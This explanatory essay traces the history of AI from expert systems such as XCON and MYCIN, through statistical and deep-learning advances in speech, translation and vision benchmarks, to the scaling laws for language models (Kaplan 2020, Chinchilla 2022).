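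XCON arrived at DEC in 1980 with about 750 rules. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, Polit reported that it had grown to 2,500 rules a few years later and was configuring every VAX-11 computer the company made in the United States. Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, credit XCON with processing 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and saving DEC $25 million a year. Another common figure is $40 million over six years, or about $6.7 million a year. Even by the lower figure, XCON was a real practical success, because a company with no stake in symbolic AI as a theory relied on it for its core business.

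DEC found it hard to keep XCON up to date. Most of the engineers it put in charge were not AI specialists, and none of them knew the language in which McDermott had written the rules. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the system themselves. To avoid the same problem again, DEC set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

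DEC's products also kept changing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 changes a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it harder and harder to change. Wright (1993), in a conference paper on a later product-configuration system, judged that R1's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid.

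Any program that configures computers needs updating when the computers change. Rules were supposed to make this easy, because people could add, remove or correct each one separately, but in practice rules affect one another. For example, one rule might put a disk controller into the last free slot of a cabinet and leave no room for the card that another rule tries to add later. Anyone who changes a rule may therefore have to check it against the rest.

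A system with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of rules, so 1,000 rules make 499,500 pairs and 10,000 rules make 49,995,000. Ten times as many rules make about a hundred times as many pairs. As XCON gained rules, its number of possible pairs grew according to the same formula.

| Date | Rules in XCON | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 750 | 280,875 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | 3,123,750 |
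| 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 |

Nobody has to inspect all 19 million pairs, because most rules have nothing to do with each other and an index can list the rules that mention the same part. But even if only one pair in a thousand interacts, an eightfold increase in rules raises the number of interactions from about 280 to about 19,000. DEC responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it to give the rules more structure. This further spending on the method suggests that DEC still considered XCON worth having.

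### Why search couldn't replace knowledge

If writing knowledge down takes so much work, a designer might prefer to give the program only the basic rules of a problem and let it search for the answer. But the number of possibilities grows rapidly as a search gets longer, a problem called combinatorial explosion. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, must consider 35¹⁰ sequences, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. At a billion sequences a second, that would take about 32 days, and looking one move further would take about three years. Because each extra move multiplies the work by 35, even a computer ten times as fast couldn't search one move further in the same time.

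Expert systems avoided much of this by using knowledge to decide what not to consider. MYCIN could identify 120 organisms. If it always recommended treatment for the six most likely, there would be more than three billion possible combinations. MYCIN never listed them, because it used its rules to gather evidence for and against each organism separately. But people had to supply all of this knowledge by hand.

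A symbolic program could therefore avoid the combinatorial explosion only with more rules or a search method that skipped nearly all the possibilities. Researchers found such methods in some areas, including chess, and had lasting success with them, but they found none for most everyday problems.

### Two collapses in funding

The first crisis centred on combinatorial explosion. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, which funded university research in Britain. He concluded that the field had failed to achieve its "grandiose objectives" and that combinatorial explosion would confine many of its best methods to toy problems. McCarthy, who opposed Lighthill in a televised debate, later replied that AI researchers had known about the problem from the beginning. British AI research shrank to a few universities and did not revive on a large scale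 until the government launched the Alvey programme in 1983.

The Lighthill report came too early to be a judgement on expert systems, and its effects outside Britain are easy to overstate. DARPA, the American defence research agency, also cut its AI spending in the mid-1970s, and the large laboratories lost funding. But the field as a whole kept growing. Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978.

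The collapse of the late 1980s was more severe. Many companies had developed their expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of American AI researchers. In 1987 buyers stopped buying these machines because ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun could now run Lisp well enough. The Lisp machine industry, worth half a billion dollars, disappeared in about a year. In the 1990s many companies abandoned their expert systems too.

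Japan's Fifth Generation project ended soon afterwards. The government had started it in 1982 and spent more than 50 billion yen over ten years on parallel computers that ran logic programs. The plans included machines that would converse, translate and reason like specialists. The engineers built working computers but did not achieve those goals, and general-purpose machines caught up with the special hardware. Fear of Japanese competition had helped to justify Alvey in Britain and a large DARPA programme in the United States, so the project's disappointing results also weakened the case for spending elsewhere.

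Investors stopped backing expert-system start-ups, and grants became harder to win. According to Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point around 1999. Most established academics stayed where they were, but the shortage of grants hit graduate students and postdoctoral researchers hardest, which may help explain why so few newcomers took up symbolic work.

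### Did the results fail, or were the expectations too high?

Shortliffe, who designed MYCIN, told Scientific American that unrealistic expectations had been a major problem for medical AI. He had reason to prefer this explanation, but there is good evidence for it. The MYCIN team recalled that after an early demonstration, government agencies thought hospitals could have the program as soon as someone added the other infections. The agencies seemed to think that copying sentences from textbooks into rules would produce clinical expertise. Speakers at the main American AI conference warned as early as 1984 that the enthusiasm was out of control, and Polit's account of XCON ended with advice to companies not to expect too much.

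The Lisp-machine collapse is also weak evidence about whether hand-written rules worked. Customers moved to cheaper computers that ran the same programs, so the hardware makers could have gone bankrupt even if every expert system had worked well.

High expectations explain why the fall was so sudden, but the results better explain why symbolic AI failed to recover its lead once expectations had dropped. Expert systems did the jobs they were built for, sometimes extremely well, but they became more expensive to extend as they grew. MYCIN's specialists had less time to give as the subject became more complex, and XCON's rules interfered with one another more as their number increased. The investment boom had depended on each new rule making a system more valuable at little extra cost. The second step of the impact-area argument, that symbolic AI stopped producing results, is therefore too strong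 for this period. Symbolic AI kept its existing results, but new ones cost more than most buyers would pay.

Defenders of the technology reply that much of it never went away. In the 1980s, people used "expert system" for almost anything that automated a complex process with explicit rules. During the 1990s, according to Communications of the ACM, companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic", and rule-based automation became central to network security. Some development groups carried on inside their companies but stopped mentioning AI.

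The reply is convincing about usefulness, but it applies mainly to problems whose rules already exist. A bank decides its own lending rules, so nobody has to extract them from a specialist's intuition, and a program that follows them exactly is correct by definition. The MYCIN team found the same advantage when they chose cancer chemotherapy as their next subject. Hospitals give experimental chemotherapy according to detailed written protocols, which supplied most of the knowledge for the new program, ONCOCIN, although specialists still had to say how it should handle unusual cases. The team also designed it to replace a form that doctors already filled in by hand. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981, after half an hour of training, and spent five to seven minutes on each patient. No written rules or protocols like these exist for recognising a spoken word or a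 face in a photograph.

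## How did learned systems take over speech, translation and vision?

People understand speech, translate sentences and recognise faces without being able to say how they do it. The MYCIN team could get rules by interviewing a specialist, but the builders of early speech, translation and vision programs had to invent their own. Learned systems eventually replaced the hand-built ones in all three areas. In speech and translation, statistical methods replaced rules first, and neural networks replaced the statistical methods one or two decades later.

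### Speech: from expert knowledge to probabilities

In 1971 DARPA started Speech Understanding Research, a five-year programme to build a system that could handle connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than one sentence in ten. Most of the contractors combined hand-written knowledge about sounds, pronunciation, grammar and the subject of conversation. Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, had a separate module for each kind of knowledge. The modules wrote guesses about the utterance into a shared area of memory, and each could raise or lower the scores of the others' guesses.

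Only Harpy, a second system from Carnegie Mellon, met DARPA's goal, understanding about 95% of its test sentences. Its builders had put all their knowledge into one large network of possible sounds, which the program searched for the best path. They also used a very restricted grammar that left about 33 possible words on average at each point in a sentence. Two other contractors chose different subjects, with several times as many possible words at each point, and did much worse. Nobody could tell how much of Harpy's lead came from a better method and how much from an easier test.

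At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's group had been working on speech since 1972 with a different idea. They treated recognition as a problem of guessing which words most probably lay behind a stretch of sound. If A stands for the sounds and W for a sequence of words, the program looks for the W that makes this product largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model estimates P(A | W), the probability of hearing those sounds if someone says those words. The language model estimates P(W), the probability that someone would say those words at all. Suppose a recording fits "an ice man" slightly better than "a nice man", with acoustic probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03. If "a nice man" turns up 100 times in a million comparable phrases and "an ice man" only once, multiplying P(A | W) by P(W) gives 0.00000004 for "an ice man" and 0.000003 for "a nice man". The program picks "a nice man", which is 75 times as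 probable, without a hand-written rule about articles or adjectives.

The acoustic model had to cope with people speaking at different speeds. IBM and others used hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a chain of states that each produce short slices of sound. A state can repeat, so slow and fast pronunciations pass through the same chain. For each state, a mixture of bell curves, called a Gaussian mixture, measures how well a slice of sound fits. Expectation–maximisation sets the model's parameters from recordings. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, called the introduction of expectation–maximisation the biggest single advance in speech recognition.

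These statistical systems no longer had hand-written language rules at their core, but they still contained a good deal of human design. Engineers converted the sound wave into a short list of numbers, chosen to discard whatever they thought irrelevant to telling words apart, and people usually wrote the pronunciation dictionary.

### Why a shared test let outsiders judge

In the late 1960s John Pierce, an influential engineer at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition and machine translation as fields that attracted money through glamour and produced little certain knowledge. The US government funded almost no research on either from the mid-1970s until 1986, when Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding on the condition that every group take the same test. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other kind of programme could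 have won American funding at the time. Church recalled that evaluation was not part of the subject when he was a graduate student in the late 1970s.

The arrangement became known as the common task method. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces it to Wayne and Jelinek, with sponsorship from DARPA and data from IBM. Bill Highleyman, a doctoral student working on handwritten characters, had already done something similar in 1959, when he mailed his dataset to other researchers so they could try their own methods on it.

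*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a modern benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public ranking. In speech recognition, the problem is to turn a recording into words. Contestants train their programs on one set of recordings, and the organisers test the programs on another. The usual metric is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "put the kettle on" and the program writes "put a kettle", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 50%.

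Before shared tests, laboratories demonstrated their systems on their own examples. Judging a program built on a theory of phonetics required knowing phonetics, and the people who knew it often belonged to one of the competing schools. Anyone could compare word error rates on unseen recordings. A linguist who believed that counting words had nothing to do with understanding language would still have to explain why the program that counted words made fewer mistakes.

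Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together enough to make the score a fair estimate of a program's average error on new examples: nobody has used the evaluation data to build the program, the examples are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. Even then, the estimate covers only new examples from the same source, so a program that scores well on telephone calls may still recognize speech poorly in a noisy kitchen.

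Speech researchers disliked the tests at first and complained that it was like being back at school. Later they began testing their own systems every hour. *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes this as hill climbing, in which researchers make a small change and can quickly see whether it helps. It also credits the DARPA and IBM efforts with making the field easier to enter, because newcomers had a defined goal from the start. Some groups joined the evaluations without any DARPA money.

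A shared test can still favor some methods over others. One that measures only accuracy on many examples gives no extra credit to a program that explains its answers or needs little data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that such benchmarks suit deep learning because its scores rise reliably with scale. They think this narrow focus is part of the reason rival approaches faded quickly after about 2014. The approaches they name, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, belong to statistical learning, so their argument better explains why deep learning later displaced those methods than why symbolic AI lost ground. For many uses, such as dictating a letter, accuracy was also what people outside the field wanted.

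Benchmark tests probably did more to spread statistical methods than to create them. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit DARPA with fostering the shift from symbolic AI to machine learning, but Jelinek's group had worked statistically for more than a decade before DARPA's evaluations began. In text processing, many of the researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when statistical models were already displacing rules. Some thought the field had adopted benchmarks along with methods from machine learning, while others saw them as a way of organising a community that had grown too large to coordinate through personal contacts.

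Learned systems spread quickly in speech recognition. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, presented Sphinx, a recogniser based on hidden Markov models. On DARPA's shared task of about 1,000 words, it got 94% of words right from speakers who were not in its training data, when choosing among the equivalent of about 60 equally likely words at each point. By the early 1990s nearly every group in the DARPA evaluations used hidden Markov models instead of hand-written knowledge about sounds.

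### Neural networks replace one part of the recogniser

Gaussian mixtures then remained the standard method for about twenty years. In the early 1990s, researchers used neural networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) to predict the states of a hidden Markov model. According to Hinton and colleagues, the networks improved results too little to replace Gaussian mixtures, and neither the computers nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and a lot of data.

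In 2009 two of Hinton's students at the University of Toronto, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, tried again with deeper networks. They used TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences that had come out of DARPA's speech programme, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts. In a University of Edinburgh interview (2024), Hinton said the new models were "only slightly better" than technology that others had refined over a long period. The published figures, which give the percentage of individual speech sounds that a program gets wrong, are consistent with this. A six-layer network got 22.4% wrong, while the best system with Gaussian mixtures, which appeared at about the same time, got 21.7%. An eight-layer network that worked from less processed sound reached 20.7%.

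Engineers had processed the sound heavily because Gaussian mixtures work best on numbers that are roughly independent. Neural networks don't need this independence, and the best network's error rate on TIMIT was 1.7 percentage points lower when engineers left out the final processing step.

Microsoft, Google and IBM then tested deep networks on much harder speech recognition tasks. In each case the network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. It took in several neighbouring slices of sound and gave a probability for each state of the hidden Markov model, which still handled timing. A language model still scored the word sequence. For Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations, the network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. The table gives the error rates that Hinton and colleagues collected.

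| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with far more data) | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

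The margin varied a lot and was largest on Switchboard, the benchmark people quote most often. The gain there was still substantial, since the older approach needed 2,000 hours of speech, adaptation to each speaker and several passes over the recording to match the network. Hinton championed neural networks, but some of his co-authors worked at companies whose own highly tuned systems the networks had just beaten, and those companies had little reason to exaggerate the networks' results.

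The researchers also found that they had been partly wrong about why the networks worked. They had revived deep networks with pretraining, which builds up the layers one at a time before the main training starts, but on Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. Most of the gain came from giving the network neighbouring slices of sound as input and training it to predict each sound in the context of the sounds around it. The networks also learned from labels produced by an older system that used Gaussian mixtures.

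By 2012 Google had put a neural acoustic model into Android phones. Hinton recalled that Android's speech recognition suddenly caught up with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and that neural networks later took over the rest of the recogniser. Speech supports the impact-area argument well, since within about three years the gain showed up on public tests and in a product used by millions. However, the neural networks beat a statistical system with hand-designed inputs, not a symbolic one. Statistical methods had already beaten rule-based ones some twenty years earlier.

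### Translation: learning from parallel texts

Georgetown University and IBM gave the first public demonstration of machine translation in 1954, using a vocabulary of 250 Russian words and six grammar rules. For the next four decades, according to Oregon State University's lecture notes on AI, bilingual experts wrote the rules by hand for each pair of languages. A typical program analysed a sentence's grammar, replaced its words and structures with those of the target language, and then put the new sentence in order. In 1966 a committee led by Pierce told the US government that machine translation had not lived up to its promise, and most American funding stopped. Rule-based translation remained in practical use, though. The US Air Force used a program called SYSTRAN to translate Russian documents from 1970, and the European Commission adopted it a few years later.

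In the late 1980s members of Jelinek's group at IBM applied their speech formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, their program looked for the English sentence E with the largest value of P(F | E) × P(E). The language model, P(E), favoured good English, and the translation model, P(F | E), favoured English that corresponded to the French. They trained the translation model on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

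The records show which sentences correspond, but not which words. IBM's simplest model matches the words by starting with a guess and correcting it. Suppose it has only two pairs of phrases, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur", and that each English word is initially equally likely to produce any of the three French words.

1. In each pair, the program divides every French word evenly between the two English words. "The" gets half of "la" from each pair, half of "maison" and half of "fleur", which makes two words in all. One of the two is "la", so the probability that "the" produces "la" rises from 1/3 to 1/2.
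2. It divides the French words again in proportion to the new probabilities. "House" now produces "maison" with a probability of 0.50, and "the" does so with only 0.25, so "house" gets two thirds of "maison".
3. It recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

| Round | "the" → "la" | "the" → "maison" | "house" → "maison" | "house" → "la" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
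| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The program builds a small bilingual dictionary by itself. "La" appears wherever "the" does, so the program links the two, which leaves "maison" to pair with "house". With millions of words instead of eight, the same procedure gives usable translation probabilities, although a model this simple does not account for word order.

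In the early 1990s, DARPA used human judges to compare IBM's full system, Candide, with SYSTRAN. In 1993 Candide scored higher for fluency, by 0.58 to 0.54, but SYSTRAN scored higher for adequacy, meaning how much of the original content came through, by 0.74 to 0.67. Candide's result was remarkable for a system without linguists' rules, but people who wanted to know the content of a French document still had reason to stay with SYSTRAN.

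Statistical translation took about another decade to pull clearly ahead. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers moved from translating single words to translating phrases, meaning any run of words that was translated as a unit in the data. A word-by-word model has trouble with "pomme de terre", literally "apple of earth", but a phrase-based system can store it as "potato". In 2002, IBM researchers introduced BLEU, an automatic score based on how many runs of one to four words in a translation also appear in human translations of the same sentence. The score runs from 0 to 1, and developers could compute it for free without waiting for human judges.

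In an evaluation that the US standards agency NIST held in 2005, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 on Arabic under the BLEU metric, and SYSTRAN scored 0.11. BLEU exaggerated the gap, because researchers at Edinburgh showed the following year that it badly underestimated SYSTRAN's quality as judged by human readers. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of human translators, which statistical systems learn to reproduce from their training data, so a good translation in different words scores poorly.

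According to Oregon State University's notes, statistical translation was the dominant approach by the late 1990s. But most people who translated text on the web in those years were using rule-based systems. SYSTRAN ran the popular Babel Fish service from 1997, and Google relied on SYSTRAN for most languages until 2007. So researchers moved to statistical translation well before it was clearly the better product. They were probably responding to its steady improvement, its success in speech and the ease of adding a new language, which needed parallel texts but no new grammar. This timing counts against the strict form of the impact-area argument, that attention follows results in use. It suggests that researchers will move to a method that is improving quickly on a test they trust.

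In translation, too, the main rival to neural networks was an earlier statistical method, the phrase-based system, rather than hand-written rules. A phrase-based system has separately built parts for phrases, word order and fluency, which engineers balance against one another. A neural translator is a single network that reads the whole source sentence, then writes the translation a piece at a time, taking account of what it has already written. In 2014 Google researchers including Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, averaged the predictions of five such networks and scored 0.348 on a standard English–French test, against 0.333 for a phrase-based system. The lead was small, but researchers had been refining the phrase-based approach for more than a decade.

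By 2016 neural translation had a large lead. In that year's edition of the field's annual translation contest, the University of Edinburgh's neural systems were best or tied for best in seven of the eight translation directions they entered, among contestants who used only the supplied data. That autumn Google began replacing its phrase-based service with a neural one. Human raters who compared the two on simple, isolated sentences found about 60% fewer errors in the neural translations, on average, across several major language pairs. Long documents would have been a harder test. The objection to BLEU does not apply to this comparison, because people judged the output of a public service.

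### Vision: the 2012 ImageNet contest

In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, two leading figures in symbolic AI, asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. The work took longer than that, and over the following twenty years researchers wrote programs that interpreted images by explicit rules, usually in narrow settings. One of these programs identified runways and terminal buildings in aerial photographs of airports. It was called SPAM, and John McDermott, who wrote XCON, helped develop it.

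By the 2000s the leading vision systems learned from examples, but only in their later stages. The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest shows how such a pipeline worked:

1. Cut a photograph into thousands of small overlapping patches.
2. Describe each patch with a fixed recipe. The best-known recipe, SIFT, records how strong the edges are in each of eight directions in different parts of the patch.
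3. Summarise how the photograph's patches differ from typical patches in a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector.
4. For each category, such as "leopard", learn a set of weights for these numbers and add up the weighted total, much as a spam filter does.

People had designed the recipe in the second step over many years, and the data had no influence on it. Most vision researchers believed that a good system needed such careful design. Neural-network researchers, a small minority at the time, wanted the program to learn every step.

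ImageNet let researchers test both sides' systems on the same images. Li Fei-Fei, then at Princeton and later at Stanford, led the collection of over 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. The annual contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million of the photographs for training and 150,000 images for testing. A program could name five categories for each image, and its top-5 error rate was the share of images for which the correct category was not among them.

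Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network now called AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position. The first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights per filter. Nobody specified what the filters should detect. After training, many responded to edges at a particular angle, much like the hand-designed recipe, and others to patches of colour. Seven more layers built on these, for a total of 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on two graphics processors.

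AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. AlexNet's figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. Without the extra images, a single network had an error of 18.2%, and an average of five had 16.4%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the fairer comparison is 16.4% against 26.2%, a gap of almost ten percentage points. Luck in the choice of test photographs can't explain that gap, because with 150,000 images the chance variation in an error rate of 26.2% is about √(0.262 × 0.738 / 150,000), or 0.11 percentage points.

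The wide margin made this result hard to dispute. A French vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when Krizhevsky presented it, leading figures in the audience objected that such a method could not work. The people who had lost "weren't exactly formal logic people", this researcher said. They thought that a designer should understand and be able to explain each step of the program. They shared this belief with the builders of expert systems, even though their own classifiers learned from data.

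Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, argued in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that the benchmark was essential. He thought deep learning carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after it produced striking results on a test the community understood. Without such tests, he argued, the change might have come many years later or not at all. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that the vision community switched to deep networks within a year or two. By 2015, better hardware, more layers and other technical advances had cut the error by another factor of three.

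Vision researchers switched to deep networks because of a benchmark, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and others put the networks into wide use during the switch. As in translation, researchers relied on a shared test before they had practical results.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of a series of case studies on sudden technological jumps, compares AlexNet with earlier progress in the ImageNet contest. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At that pace, the 2012 winner would have had an error of 23.4%, and the contest would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% about three years later. A straight line may be the wrong pattern, because errors get harder to remove as fewer remain. Under two other ways of drawing the trend, AlexNet was four or six years ahead. These estimates are rough because they rest on a single interval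 between two contests, but all of them put the jump at several years rather than decades.

### Object detection: a jump or the same old trend?

Contest scores show that deep learning mostly continued an existing trend in object detection. A detector has to draw a box around every object of a given kind in a photograph, which is harder than naming the main object. The standard test was the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, which its organisers, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describe as an annual contest with public photographs from Flickr and standard scoring software. Its scoring measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100%. It rises when a program finds more of the objects and falls when the program draws boxes in the wrong places.

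The best contest scores rose about six percentage points a year, from about 17% in 2007 to about 41% in 2011, all from detectors that used hand-designed features. The score did not improve in 2012. Late in 2013, researchers at Berkeley built a detector called R-CNN around a network like AlexNet, and it reached about 53%. A deeper network raised this to about 62% in 2014. The table compares these scores with a straight line that continues the early trend.

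| Year | Best score | Six points a year from 2007 | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 17% | 17% | Hand-designed |
| 2008 | 23% | 23% | Hand-designed |
| 2009 | 28% | 29% | Hand-designed |
| 2010 | 37% | 35% | Hand-designed |
| 2011 | 41% | 41% | Hand-designed |
| 2012 | 41% | 47% | Hand-designed |
| 2013 | 53% | 53% | Learned |
| 2014 | 62% | 59% | Learned |

Deep learning returned detection scores to the straight-line trend that hand-designed methods had followed until 2011. The match is partly a coincidence, because the test photographs changed over the years and progress need not follow a straight line. But someone who saw only the scores for 2007, 2011 and 2014 would have no reason to suspect that the field had replaced its methods in between.

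R-CNN was also a hybrid. A conventional program first picked out about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object. The network turned each region into a list of numbers, and support vector machines used those numbers to classify the region. The network replaced the hand-designed description of the image and left the rest of the pipeline in place, as had happened in speech. The contest offered only several thousand labelled photographs, too few to train such a large network from scratch, so the Berkeley group trained it on ImageNet first and then adjusted it for the contest.

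Object detection stopped improving in 2012, perhaps because hand-designed methods had run out of room to improve. *Object Detection with Deep Learning* (2018), a review of the subject, supports this reading when it describes the older detectors as complex combinations of many features whose performance easily stagnated. But a single flat year may mean little, and the older methods might have started improving again. Detection researchers moved on without knowing which was right, because they had seen the ImageNet results and had a new method that beat the best older detectors by more than ten points on their own test.

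The impact-area argument holds as long as deep learning kept improving after its rivals had stopped, even if there was no sudden speed-up. But the gains had to continue, and a rise from 41% to 53% could have been followed by another plateau.

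## Why did deep learning keep improving as it was scaled up?

The best measurements of how deep learning improves with scale come from language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, because researchers have trained them at many sizes and recorded how much each increase helped.

### One procedure for any amount of text

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training repeats four steps:

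1. The training program shows the network some text and withholds the next token.
2. The network gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them.
3. The program calculates the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If p was 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If p was 0.05, the loss is 3.0.
4. The program uses backpropagation to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

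Text already contains the answers a model is trained to predict, so nobody has to label it the way people labelled the photographs in ImageNet. To train on ten times as much text, a developer needs the text and the computation to process it, but the four steps stay the same. Large training runs do take big engineering teams and a lot of work to collect and clean the text, but people don't have to write down what a model should learn from each sentence.

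In a symbolic system, someone has to write each new piece of knowledge and may also have to check it against the existing rules, as XCON's maintainers did. A neural network has vastly more weights than such a system has rules, and the weights also affect one another, but training adjusts them all together. If a change that helps with recipes makes the network worse at legal contracts, the loss on the next contract goes up and training corrects for it.

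### The scaling law of 2020

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described how fast the loss falls. They worked mainly with transformers, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier token in the text. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, and they trained them on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When model size and data grew in the right proportion, the loss L fell as a power of the training computation C:

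L ∝ C^−a, with a ≈ 0.05

Using ten times the computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, whatever the starting amount of computation. Using a hundred times the computation multiplies it by 0.89², or about 0.79. The table applies the formula to a model that starts with a loss of 3.0. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Computation | Loss multiplied by | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
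|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10× | 0.89 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100× | 0.79 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000× | 0.71 | 2.12 | 12.0% |
| 1,000,000× | 0.50 | 1.50 | 22.2% |

Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times as much. Each tenfold increase also reduces the loss by less than the one before, first by 0.33 and then by 0.29. These returns are poor but predictable. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can train a series of small models, draw a line through their losses, and estimate the loss of a model that needs a hundred times the computation before training it.

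Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening at the largest sizes they tried. They knew it had to flatten eventually, because text can't be predicted perfectly, and they said they had no solid theoretical explanation for the trend. Theorists are still cautious, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits to data, with slopes that can differ from one experimental range to another.

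### How a small fall in loss can bring a new ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens aren't a test of any particular skill. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a sum, and learning to add raises the probability a model gives the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens drops by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average over all tokens drops by only 0.045, which is less than 2% of an average loss of 2.38.

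Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in 200. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. An improvement of nine percentage points per step therefore turns a program that almost always fails into one that succeeds more often than not.

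Kaplan's team compared the loss with statistics on economic growth, which rise smoothly without showing which inventions lie behind the rise. Similarly, their scaling law forecasts the average loss but not which abilities will appear or when. Kaplan and colleagues thought researchers still had to check whether a lower loss led to better results on useful language tasks.

### The 2022 correction

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues favored larger models, recommending about five times as many weights and only twice as much data for ten times the computation. Over the next two years, companies built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

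Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. They trained more than 400 models, and in one set of experiments they fixed the amount of computation, varied the size of the model and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They concluded that weights and tokens should grow at the same rate. Ten times the computation should go into about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about ten. Their formula for the loss has three parts:

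L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the number of weights, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to weights stays almost constant, at about 20, for any amount of training compute because the two exponents are nearly equal.

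Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion on a full-size model. Google's DeepMind had already built Gopher, with 280 billion weights. Hoffmann's team predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better with the same amount of computation, and they trained one called Chinchilla. The table shows both models and the losses the formula gives for them, using constants from a later re-analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

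| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

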